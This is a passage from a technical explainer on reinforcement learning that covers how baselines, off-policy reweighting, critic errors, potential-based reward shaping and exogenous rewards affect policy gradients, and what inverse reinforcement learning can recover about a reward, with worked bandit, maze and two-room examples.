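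Such a failure can be permanent. Each pull of the worse arm lowers the log-odds of the better arm by at least the step size, so the better arm's probability falls exponentially. If training starts from even odds with a step size of 1, the probability that the agent pulls the worse arm at every step is

0.5 × 0.881 × 0.958 × 0.985 × 0.994 × … ≈ 0.41

The factors approach 1 so quickly that their infinite product stays above zero. Chung and colleagues proved that this probability is positive for any negative constant baseline and any positive step size.

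Permanent failure in this bandit occurs with natural policy gradients but not with ordinary ones. When the agent pulls the worse arm, the ordinary score is proportional to the probability p of the better arm, so the steps shrink as p does. After t such pulls in a row, p has fallen only to roughly a constant divided by t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, the agent is certain to pull the better arm again eventually. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient converges in probability to the better arm. In their experiments, ordinary gradients with a negative baseline could still stay near the worse arm for a long time, so both kinds of gradient can commit early.

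The baseline with the least variance is therefore not always the best. Chung and colleagues proved that, for the natural gradient, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal arm in the three-armed bandit with positive probability. A noisier baseline between the best and second-best rewards leads to the best arm with probability one. With a baseline of 0.85, the multipliers are +0.15, −0.15 and −0.85, so every update makes the best arm more likely, whichever arm the agent pulled. An agent can't normally choose such a baseline in advance, because it would need to know the two highest rewards.

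The state value is a more practical choice, and Mei and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* why it works with natural gradients. Without a baseline and with positive rewards, the natural gradient can converge to a suboptimal policy even if each pull returns the arm's true mean reward. They proved that with the exact state value as the baseline, the natural gradient almost surely converges to an optimal policy, and the shortfall in expected reward shrinks at a rate of O(1/t). The variance of the gradient is unbounded in both cases, because the update divides by probabilities that may approach zero, so a reduction in variance can't explain the difference.

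They attribute this to the baseline making updates less aggressive as the policy commits. Suppose the policy in the three-armed bandit has almost abandoned the best arm and chooses the arm worth 0.7 with probability q, so the state value is about 0.7q. Without a baseline, each pull of that arm has a multiplier of 0.7, whatever the value of q. Subtracting the state value reduces the multiplier to about 0.7(1 − q), which is 0.07 at q = 0.9 and 0.007 at q = 0.99. The other arms' probabilities then fall no faster than about 1/t, so the agent keeps trying them.

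The theorem requires more information than a typical agent has. The baseline is the exact expected reward, and when rewards are noisy, the step size depends on the true gap between the sampled arm's reward and that expectation. For tasks with many states, Mei and colleagues also assume that episodes can start in any state. A learned critic only approximates these conditions.

Chung and colleagues tested a longer task, a 10 × 10 grid divided into four rooms, again with natural gradients. Two rooms next to the starting room had goals with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room had a goal with a reward of 1. They computed every action value exactly, so there was no critic error, and shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down in every state. Agents with lower baselines became nearly deterministic sooner and tended to get lower returns. With a shift of −1, the agent settled on a policy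 that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines tended to get higher returns but did not fully converge to the best policy.

In these experiments, the baseline changes how soon a policy settles on an action and which one it settles on, partly by changing the data the agent collects next. An offset shared by all returns still doesn't indicate which action is better. It changes the sign and size of noisy steps, and a baseline that rises by the same amount as the returns removes this effect.

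### Data from another policy

As one remedy, Chung and colleagues propose choosing actions with a separate policy that keeps trying every arm, and reweighting the samples. They proved that the natural gradient then reaches the best arm with any bounded baseline, provided that the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than 1/√t. The reweighting is essential because without it, the baseline changes even the average update.

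Suppose another policy μ chooses the actions and the agent applies the usual update without correction. For a softmax policy π, the average score with respect to the logits is then μ − π instead of zero, because the one-hot vector of the sampled action averages to μ. The average update becomes

Σ_a μ(a) r(a) (one-hot(a) − π) − b(μ − π)

The term −b(μ − π) is zero only if the baseline b is zero or π equals μ, the policy that collected the data. A positive baseline pushes π away from μ, and a negative one pulls π toward it.

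At the junction, the current policy goes left 80% of the time. Suppose the data come from a policy that goes left half the time. With no baseline, the average push on the left logit is

0.5 × 9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 4 × (−0.8) = −0.7

which points the wrong way. The extra term contributes −b × (0.5 − 0.8) = +0.3b, so the push turns positive once the baseline exceeds about 2.3.

The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each sample by the ratio π(a)/μ(a). If μ gives some probability to every action that π can choose, the baseline's contribution is

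−b Σ_a μ(a) × (π(a)/μ(a)) × (one-hot(a) − π) = −b(π − π) = 0

and invariance returns. Many implementations cap the ratio to limit noise. With a cap of 1, each action counts in proportion to the smaller of π(a) and μ(a), which is 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right. The left component of the baseline's contribution is then −b × (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.8) = +0.06b, where 0.7 is the sum of the two capped probabilities. Capping leaves a fifth of the original effect in this example.

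| Baseline | Average push on left logit, no weights | Average push, weights capped at 1 | Average push, full weights | Final probability of left, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −3.1 | −0.22 | +0.8 | 59% |
| 0 | −0.7 | +0.26 | +0.8 | 69% |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.44 | +0.8 | 86% |
| 5 | +0.8 | +0.56 | +0.8 | 100% |
| 8 | +1.7 | +0.74 | +0.8 | 100% |

The last column shows the policy that repeated training on the same data would reach. When the data come from another policy and are unweighted, the baseline can change this final policy, whereas in on-policy training it affects only the noise. At a baseline of 5, the minimum-variance baseline for the junction, both actions give the same update, so the average unweighted update equals the true gradient however often each action appears in the data.

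Full weights are hard to use with language models because the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the response has a weight of about 21,000. Practical methods usually weight each token by its own ratio instead, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains. This gives a biased estimate of the policy gradient, because the preceding text still comes from the old model. A baseline fixed before the token is sampled still cancels, because the one-step calculation above applies separately after each piece of preceding text, but clipping the ratios breaks that cancellation.

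Off-policy data are common in language-model training, since generating responses is slow and a model often learns from responses that an earlier version of itself wrote. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens if developers omit the weights altogether and treat the baseline as a setting to tune. For a softmax with free logits, they found the policy that training approaches when μ stays fixed. Let m be the mean reward under μ. If b is below m, the limit is

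π*(a) = max(0, μ(a)(r(a) − b) − τ)/(m − b)

where the constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy earns at least as much as μ on average. As b rises, fewer actions keep any probability. When b reaches m, the policy usually collapses onto the single action with the largest μ(a)(r(a) − b), which need not be the best one. Above m, the outcome can also depend on the starting policy.

In a three-armed example from Yao and colleagues, the rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy chooses the arms with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.58. With this mean as the baseline, the logits change at constant rates of −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second arm's logit rises fastest because the old policy sampled it six times as often as the best arm, so the policy converges to the second arm instead of the best one.

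With a baseline of 0, the formula gives limiting probabilities of 0, 0.83 and 0.17. The expected reward rises to about 0.83, compared with 0.8 for the second arm alone, and the best arm keeps a nonzero probability. If the agent then collects new data with this policy and repeats the process, the odds of the best arm relative to the second grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in each round. After 20 rounds, counting the initial one, the best arm has a probability of about 94%. A baseline slightly below the mean is not enough to preserve the best arm. In this example, the baseline must be below 0.4 for the best arm to keep a nonzero probability after the first round. A much lower baseline preserves the best arm but slows learning. At −1, the odds grow by a factor of only about 1.11 per round.

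Arnal and colleagues found the same abrupt change in a bandit with 100 arms and a mean reward of about 0.54 under the old policy. The final policy still used many arms when the baseline was just below this mean, but only one when the baseline was at or above it. They then repeated the procedure 40 times, each time using the latest policy to collect the data. Baselines below the old policy's mean reward allowed the policy to keep improving, while those at or above it left the policy stuck on a suboptimal arm.

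They also trained Llama and Qwen language models on mathematics problems, with rewards of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. The model that generated the responses was updated only every 250 steps, so it lagged behind the one in training. The baseline was the mean reward of 8 responses to the same prompt, plus an adjustment. In a test with Llama 8B, all seven runs with no adjustment collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable, while raising it above the mean made training collapse sooner.

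Results from another group are less uniform. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared a lowered baseline with GRPO, which clips its importance ratios, on seven sets of mathematics problems. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4, but GRPO scored higher on three of the sets, all three drawn from competitions. A lowered baseline can stabilise training but may not be the best choice for every task.

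Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that using a baseline b without weights adds −b × KL(μ‖π) to the loss. KL(μ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under μ of log(μ/π), and it measures the distance between the two policies. A negative baseline therefore penalises distance from μ, and a positive one rewards it. This matches the softmax term derived above, because the gradient of KL(μ‖π) with respect to the logits is π − μ.

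Rewarding distance is risky because the divergence has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it by driving the probability of a single old response toward zero. In on-policy training, a response is sampled less often as it becomes less probable, so its influence fades, but in a fixed dataset it appears as often as before. When Le Roux and colleagues trained a language model with unweighted REINFORCE on rewards of +1 and −1, the model improved at first and then collapsed, producing mostly responses without a valid final answer.

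Their own method gives full weight to responses with positive multipliers and caps the importance weight at 1 for those with negative multipliers. An incorrect response therefore loses influence as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Under this scheme, the baseline controls the balance between successes and failures. If a fraction p of the responses is correct, the baseline changes their effective share to

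p(1 − b)/(p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b))

On grade-school mathematics problems, test accuracy was highest when correct responses had an effective share of about 10–20%, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the actual data. When half the responses were correct, that effective share corresponded to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, although the mean reward was 0.

Le Roux and colleagues thus got their best results with a baseline above the mean reward, while Arnal and colleagues recommend one slightly below it. How each method treats failures probably explains much of the difference. Without weights, a high baseline keeps lowering the probability of old failures, however improbable they have become. Capped weights shrink this effect as the failures become less probable, so the model can learn more from them before training becomes unstable. The best baseline off-policy therefore depends on the rest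 of the update rule, whereas the choice of baseline never changes the average on-policy gradient.

A lowered baseline can also be read as an instruction to imitate the old policy. If the baseline is the group mean minus δ, the multiplier is

r − (mean − δ) = (r − mean) + δ

The first part gives the usual group-mean update. The second part raises the probability of every response in the data, whatever its reward, by the same rule as supervised training. Yao and colleagues describe the second part as regularisation, since it keeps the new policy close to the old one.

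Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, connect the same pull to pessimism, a principle for learning from fixed datasets. Estimates for rarely sampled actions are unreliable, so an agent that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick an overestimate. A pessimistic method therefore favours actions that the data cover well. Their guarantee for the plain group-mean update requires data that cover every policy the agent might consider, but with the lowered baseline the data need to cover only the policy that the result is compared with. The required shift in the baseline shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts in the dataset.

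Cao and colleagues subtract a penalty, β log(π/π_ref), from the reward throughout their analysis, where π_ref is a reference policy and β sets the penalty's strength. At the optimal policy, the reward minus this penalty is the same for every response. A baseline equal to this common value makes every multiplier zero, so the optimal policy does not change, whichever policy μ supplied the data. If the baseline is lower by δ, every multiplier equals δ and the average update is δ(μ − π), which pulls the policy toward μ. Arnal and colleagues studied the reward without the penalty, so the guarantee applies to a method similar, but not identical, to the one that the earlier experiments tested.

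The baseline also matters in methods that drop the weights and instead penalise squared changes in the log-probability of each response. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) show in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* that subtracting a constant from every advantage for a prompt changes the target policy of these methods. The effect depends on the average of exp(A/β) under the old policy, where A is the advantage and β is the strength of the penalty. The target policy shifts toward high-reward responses more cautiously than an exponential rule would if this average is above 1, and more aggressively if it is below 1. Advantages measured from the true mean reward always give an average of at least 1, and lowering the baseline by β multiplies the average by e, about 2.7. Sakhi and colleagues recommend this shift and found that it made training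 more stable when the data came from much older versions of the model.

Developers can also avoid the problem by sampling every batch from the current policy. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) combines exact on-policy sampling with a minimum-variance baseline and reports more stable training and more varied responses. However, the model must then generate new responses after every update.

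### Critic errors at the next state

A critic's estimate can enter the actor's update in two places. In the one-step error δ = r + γV̂(s') − V̂(s), the estimate for the current state is a baseline, while the estimate for the next state stands in for future rewards. The same mistake has different consequences in each place. Write V̂(s) = V(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the critic's error and the data come from the current policy. Then

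E[δ | s, a] = A(s,a) + γE[e(s') | s, a] − e(s)

E[δ ∇ log π | s] = E[A ∇ log π | s] + γE[e(s') ∇ log π | s]

The error e(s) drops out of the second line, as any baseline does. The error at the next state remains because the action influences which state comes next. It cancels only if its average is the same after every action, except in special cases where the errors' effects on the network's parameters happen to offset one another.

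If the critic outputs 11 instead of 8 at the junction but its estimate for the corridor is correct, the average push on the left logit is still +0.8. If instead its estimate for the junction is correct but it outputs 3 for the corridor instead of 10, the multiplier is 0.9 × 3 − 8 = −5.3 for going left and still −4 for going right. The average push on the left logit is then −0.21, so the policy shifts toward the worse action. It will keep doing so on average as long as the critic's estimate for the corridor stays below 4/0.9, or about 4.4.

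Even an error of the same size in every state can mislead the actor if some actions end the episode. An action that ends the episode has no next state for the critic to estimate, so the next-state error doesn't affect it. If the critic is 7 too low at both the junction and the corridor, the average push is again −0.21, because the corridor error lowers only the estimate for going left. A critic that is too high everywhere instead favours actions that prolong the episode.

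Absolute returns can therefore influence the actor early in training. Suppose both paths yield 100 more units of return, received at the end of each path. Going right then gives 104 immediately, and going left leads to a reward of about 121 in the corridor, worth 109 at the junction. Complete returns would still give an average push of +0.8. But an untrained critic that outputs 0 everywhere gives multipliers of 0 for left and 104 for right, so the average push becomes −16.6. With the original rewards and the same critic, it was −0.64. As the critic learns the corridor's value, the push returns to +0.8.

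Using real rewards for longer reduces the influence of these errors. In generalised advantage estimation, the critic's errors contribute

−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)e(sₜ₊₁) + γ²λ(1 − λ)e(sₜ₊₂) + …

to the estimated advantage. With λ = 1, only the error at the current state is left, and it cancels on average. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the next state's error has a weight of about 0.05 instead of 0.99. The weights on all later errors still add up to about 0.83 in a long episode, so a mistake shared by many later states can remain influential if one action leads to those states more often than another.

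Theoretical bounds often combine all these errors. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), which studies critics that receive more information than the actor, bounds the typical error in the estimated advantage by twice the critic's error. Such a bound limits the total error but doesn't separate errors that cancel in the actor's average update from those that change it. Two critics with the same average error can therefore train an actor very differently if one is wrong by the same amount about every action's consequences and the other is wrong only about the consequences of the best action.

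## Which rewards an actor cannot tell apart

Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return at a state never changes the exact on-policy gradient, but adding f(s) to the reward in that state can. The baseline affects only the update for the action chosen in that state. The added reward becomes part of the return of every earlier action that led there, so it can change which of those actions is best.

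### Two rooms

An agent starts in a hallway with two doors. The first leads to room A and the second to room B, and going through either gives no reward. Each room has a left and a right button, and pressing either ends the episode. In room A, the left button gives a reward of 10 and the right button 11. In room B, the rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. Rewards are not discounted, and the current policy chooses each door and each button with probability 0.5.

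Room A has a state value of 10.5, room B a value of 0.5, and the hallway a value of 5.5. In both rooms, the left button has an advantage of −0.5 and the right button an advantage of +0.5. In the hallway, the first door has an advantage of +5 and the second an advantage of −5. The difference in value between the rooms therefore determines the advantages of the doors but has no effect on those of the buttons.

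If each door instead opens onto A or B with equal probability, both doors have an action value of 5.5 and an advantage of zero, while the buttons' advantages stay at −0.5 and +0.5. None of these advantages reflects the 10-point gap between the rooms, although an accurate critic would still output 10.5 in one room and 0.5 in the other.

Return to the version in which the agent picks the room, and compare three changes an engineer could make:

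| Change | Reward for entering A | Buttons in A | Value of A | Advantage of first door | Advantages in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10, 11 | 10.5 | +5 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| Subtract a baseline of 10 from the return in A | 0 | 10, 11 | 10.5 | +5 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| Take 10 points off both buttons in A | 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| Move 10 points from the buttons in A to its entrance | 10 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | +5 | −0.5, +0.5 |

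Taking 10 points off the buttons removes the agent's reason to choose room A. Moving those points to the entrance instead leaves every advantage unchanged, so the actor's exact gradient is also unchanged. The critic, however, has to learn a new value for room A, which falls from 10.5 to 0.5.

### Potential shaping

Moving the points is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The engineer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, with Φ = 0 wherever the episode has ended, and replaces each reward by

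r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. In the two-room example, Φ is 10 in room A and 0 everywhere else. Entering A then gains 10 points, and leaving it by pressing a button loses 10.

The extra rewards from step t onward add up to

[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + γ[γΦ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + γ²[γΦ(sₜ₊₃) − Φ(sₜ₊₂)] + … = −Φ(sₜ)

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. The last positive term is zero if the episode ends, because the potential is zero after that, and discounting shrinks it to zero in an endless task. The new return is therefore Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), whatever the agent does. Shaping the reward with Φ changes complete returns exactly as subtracting the baseline b(s) = Φ(s) does, so the proof of baseline invariance covers it too.

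Engineers use shaping to speed up learning, for example by giving the agent credit for getting closer to a goal. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals, and traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential. For example, an agent that gets 1 point whenever it reaches a checkpoint can walk in circles and collect a point on each lap. If the bonus comes from a potential and there is no discounting, the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way to the checkpoint, so a lap earns nothing extra.

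*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change sure to preserve the optimal policy when the engineer knows nothing more about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes may also preserve it.

If the potential is the state value itself, Φ = V, the average reward for action a in state s becomes the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). In the two-room example, the doors would then give rewards of +5 and −5, and the buttons −0.5 and +0.5. Every state would have a value of zero under the current policy, so a critic would have nothing to learn. The actor's gradient would be the same as when room A had a value of 10.5.

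Shaping can still affect training that uses a critic, because the critic's initial estimates are wrong. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several methods that learn action values, a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with its action values raised by the potential.

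A similar argument works for an actor-critic whose critic stores one number per state. Suppose one critic sees the original rewards and has estimates V̂(s), while another sees the shaped rewards and has estimates V̂(s) − Φ(s). The second critic's one-step error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V̂(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V̂(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

which is the first critic's error. Both critics make the same correction, so they stay exactly Φ apart, and both actors receive the same multiplier on every sample. If both critics start at zero instead, the actors receive different updates until the critics have learned.

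### When two rewards give the same gradient

Potential shaping is essentially the only change to the reward that leaves the exact gradient alone. To see why, take a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate, freely adjustable logit for every action in every state, and suppose that it can reach every state. The policy gradient theorem gives

∂J/∂h(s,a) = ρ(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)

where h(s,a) is the logit and ρ(s) the discounted state visitation. In the two-room example this is 1 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for the first door and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the right button in each room. Neither ρ(s) nor π(a|s) depends on the reward, and both are positive, since a softmax gives every action some probability. Two rewards therefore produce the same gradient if and only if they produce the same advantages.

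It remains to find out which rewards share their advantages. Write r̄(s,a) for the expected reward of action a in state s. Since Q = A + V, the Bellman equation can be rearranged to

r̄(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s,a]

Suppose two rewards, labelled 1 and 2, have the same advantages. Subtracting this equation for reward 1 from the one for reward 2 makes the advantages cancel. With Φ(s) = V₁(s) − V₂(s), the rest is

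r̄₂(s,a) = r̄₁(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′) | s,a] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, applied to expected rewards. Φ is zero after an episode ends, as the definition requires, because both values are zero then. Conversely, shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference does not change.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved this second equivalence for discounted tasks in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a change to the reward an S′-redistribution if it preserves the expected reward for every state and action. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 5 in both has the same expectation as 10 in one and 0 in the other. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

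The condition does not depend on the policy, so two rewards that give the same exact gradient at one softmax policy give the same gradient at every other. Two actors that start from the same parameters and follow the exact gradients of these rewards will therefore go through the same sequence of policies. Each policy's expected return differs between the two rewards only by the average potential of the starting state, so the gap in return between any two policies is the same under both. Exact gradients thus contain information about differences in return between policies, but not about the return of any single policy.

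The equation for r̄(s,a) also shows that, for a known policy in a known environment, advantages and state values together determine every expected reward. Any set of values is compatible with any set of advantages, given a suitable reward. The two-room example has three states with two actions each, so it has six expected rewards. Advantages in a state average to zero under the policy, which leaves one free number per state, or three in total: a gap of 10 between the doors and a gap of 1 between the buttons in each room. The state values supply the other three numbers.

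In general, it takes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers to specify the advantages, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) get the same number in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by counting the dimensions that remain after removing shaping and redistribution from the space of rewards. One of their methods for removing them replaces each reward with the expectation of r − V(s) + γV(s′), which is the advantage. Two rewards are therefore equivalent exactly when this method maps them to the same function.

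### Networks that cannot adjust every state separately

Real policies have far fewer parameters than states. Two rewards with the same advantages still give any such network the same gradient, but the converse fails. The gradient stays the same if the advantages change by any function u(s,a) that satisfies

Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) u(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) = 0

The policy gradient depends only on the part of the advantage that a weighted least-squares fit on the components of the score function can capture.

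Suppose the policy network cannot distinguish the two rooms, so a single pair of logits sets the button probabilities in both. The gradient for the shared right-button logit is then the sum over the rooms, 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. If the button rewards change to 9.5 and 11.5 in room A and 0.5 each in room B, the rooms keep their values of 10.5 and 0.5, so the advantages of the doors stay at +5 and −5. The right button now has an advantage of +1 in A and 0 in B, so the shared gradient is still 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.25. The two reward functions give this network the same gradient, even though the difference between them is not a shaping term.

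Unlike equality of advantages, this match between gradients depends on the current policy. When the agent goes to room A 90% of the time and still presses each button equally often, the shared gradient is 0.25 under the original reward and 0.45 under the new one. Two rewards may therefore give a limited network the same gradient at one stage of training and different gradients at another.

### Constant bonuses

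Adding a constant c to the reward at every step of an endless discounted task raises every state's value by c/(1 − γ) and leaves every advantage unchanged. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, every value rises by 100. Skalse and Abate point out that this bonus is a case of potential shaping, with Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

In a task that always lasts T steps, without discounting, the bonus adds c to the return for each step that remains. The matching potential is −c(T − t), which is a function of the state only if the state includes the time. An actor that cannot observe the time still gets the correct exact gradient from complete returns, because the bonus adds cT to the episode's return whatever the actor does. A critic that cannot observe the time gives each state a single value, even though the state may be worth more early in the episode than late. If the agent bootstraps from such a critic,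 errors in its value for the next state can bias the actor's gradient estimate.

The bonus is not neutral when actions affect how long the episode lasts. At the maze junction, going right pays 4 at once and going left pays 10 one step later, discounted by 0.9. Adding c to every reward gives

- left: 9 + c + 0.9c
- right: 4 + c

The value of going left exceeds that of going right by 5 + 0.9c. With a penalty of 6 per step (c = −6), left is worth −2.4 and right −2, so the agent does better to go right, take the smaller reward and stop. A constant potential cannot produce this penalty, since Φ must be zero after the episode ends.

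The engineer could restore the gap of 5 by subtracting from the final reward the discounted sum of all the penalties the agent would have received had the task gone on forever. That sum is 0.9 × 6/(1 − 0.9) = 54. Going right would then be worth 4 − 6 − 54 = −56, and going left −6 + 0.9 × (10 − 6 − 54) = −51.

The same distinction applies to a language model whose output determines when a response ends. Adding a fixed bonus once per response shifts all returns equally and leaves the exact gradient unchanged, but adding one for every token favours longer responses.

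### Rewards that the agent cannot influence

Some rewards vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a mobile phone network. An agent adjusts the network's settings, and its reward is minus the number of users with low bandwidth. That number depends on the settings, but also on where users are and what they are doing, which depends on news, special events and traffic accidents.

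To make this precise, they split the state into two parts, s = (e, x). The part x is exogenous if it evolves on its own:

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | e, x, a)

The action influences e′ but not x′. They also assume that the reward is the sum of an exogenous part, which depends only on x, and an endogenous part, which may depend on e, x and the action. They prove that, under these conditions, the optimal value is V_exo(x) + V_end(e,x), and any policy optimal for the endogenous reward alone is also optimal for the full reward.

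The same split works for the policy gradient. Under any policy, the exogenous rewards still to come have the same expectation, V_exo(x), after every action. They add V_exo(x) to both Q(s,a) and V(s), so they cancel in the advantage. In expectation, an exogenous reward is a case of potential shaping with Φ = −V_exo. In the two-room example with a random room, the room is the exogenous variable, the exogenous reward is 10 in A and 0 in B, and the endogenous reward is 0 for the left button and 1 for the right.

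Two qualifications matter in practice. First, the agent must not be able to end the stream of exogenous rewards. If an action can end the episode, it determines how much of the stream the agent receives, so the agent can influence the reward. Second, x may matter when choosing an action even though its reward does not. For example, a crowded stadium lowers the phone network's reward whatever the agent does, but it may also change which settings work best.

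The exogenous reward does not bias the gradient, but it adds noise. Dietterich and colleagues measured the cost by the number of episodes needed to estimate the value of a fixed policy. If a return has variance Var, a standard inequality guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

N = Var/(δε²)

episodes. Suppose the endogenous return has a variance of 1 and the exogenous return an independent variance of 99. For an error of at most 0.5 with 95% probability, the bound is 80 episodes with the endogenous reward alone and 8,000 with the full reward. They expect gradient estimates to suffer in a similar way.

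Removing the exogenous reward lowers this bound exactly when

Var(exogenous return) > −2 Cov(exogenous return, endogenous return)

The condition fails if the exogenous and endogenous returns tend to offset each other strongly enough. For example, if their variances are 1 and 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the full return has a variance of 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and removing the exogenous part would raise the variance to 4.

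A baseline V(s) removes only the part of the exogenous return that the critic can predict from the current state. Removing the exogenous reward itself also removes the unpredictable part. This is equivalent to subtracting a baseline that depends on events after the action. Such baselines usually bias the gradient, but this one does not, because those events carry no information about which action the agent chose.

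The agent's designers may not know which variables are exogenous. Dietterich and colleagues therefore developed two algorithms that search recorded transitions for them. Each looks for the largest part of the state whose next value, given its current value, is almost independent of the action and of the rest of the state. In their experiments, separating this part from the rest of the state produced large speedups in some tasks but not in others.

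### Rescaling

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every advantage by the same constant. The gradient changes length but not direction, so an agent that divides its step size by the constant follows the original path. Multiplying the rewards by ten produces the same updates as multiplying the step size by ten, so the actor cannot tell the two apart from its updates alone.

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and scaling by a positive constant. Because the ranking includes policies that choose actions at random, it determines the relative sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

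Changes that preserve only the order of individual rewards can reverse the policy gradient. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 4 and another gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The second action is better on average, 5 against 4. Taking the square root of each reward preserves their order, but the first action now gives 2 and the second averages about 1.58, so the gradient reverses direction. Scaling only some of the rewards can also change the gradient. Multiplying the button rewards in room B by 20, to 0 and 20, would bring the room's average to 10, almost level with room A under the uniform policy.

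### Reading the reward back from a finished policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. How much of the reward can be recovered depends on how the behaviour was produced, and researchers usually assume one of a few standard models of that process. Skalse and colleagues worked out what can be inferred about the reward under each model, given unlimited data and a known environment.

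One model is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which chooses actions with probabilities

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βA*(s,a))

where A* is the advantage under an optimal policy and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. The best action in a state has A* = 0, so an observer who knows β can invert the formula:

A*(s,a) = (1/β) log[π(a|s) / (highest probability in s)]

In the two-room example with β = 0.5, such an agent takes the second door about 0.67% of the time and presses the left button about 38% of the time in either room. From these figures, the formula gives optimal advantages of −10 for the second door and −1 for the left button. The observer can't tell whether the agent earns the 10 points at the entrance to room A or inside it. In general, Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, the same ambiguity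 as for the exact gradient. They found the same for policies that maximise return plus a bonus for randomness at each step. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too.

An optimal policy reveals much less. In the two-room example, it takes the first door and presses the right button. The following rewards lead to the same optimal choices in every state:

- −1 for taking the second door
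- −1,000,000 for pressing the left button in room A
- −1 for pressing the left button in room B
- 0 for everything else

Under the original reward, entering room A and pressing the wrong button earns 10 points, while pressing the right button in room B earns 1. Under the new reward, pressing the wrong button in room A loses a million points and going to room B loses 1. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but the order of these two other policies is reversed. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards can differ in this way in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

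The exact condition for sharing optimal policies is that some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[r₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under the first reward. In other words, one can choose new state values freely, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match them, and give all other actions any lower reward. This result assumes that the observed policy uses all the optimal actions. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, because every action would be optimal.

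Recordings of an optimal agent reveal even less about the rewards than its policy does. The agent never enters room B, so its behaviour shows only that the buttons there don't give enough reward to make the second door the better choice.

Plain policy-gradient training produces neither kind of policy in finite time. After 1,000 exact gradient steps of size 0.01 from equal probabilities, an actor in the two-room example takes the first door about 99.5% of the time. It presses the right button about 93% of the time in room A but only about 54% of the time in room B, although the right button is better by 1 point in both. This happens because the agent soon rarely visits room B, which lowers ρ(s) there and shrinks the gradient for its buttons.

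An observer who modelled this policy as Boltzmann-rational, with β chosen to give the correct gap in room A, would estimate the gap between the doors at about 2 points instead of 10, and the gap in room B at about 0.06 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate analysed such mistaken assumptions in general and found that inference based on the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly if β is wrong, but not if anything else in the model is. It finds the correct optimal policies under a weaker condition, that the real policy gives every action some probability and the best actions the most. The actor in this example meets only the weaker condition. It gives the better button a higher probability, but the sizes of its probabilities depend on both the reward and the history of training.

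### New environments and new discount factors

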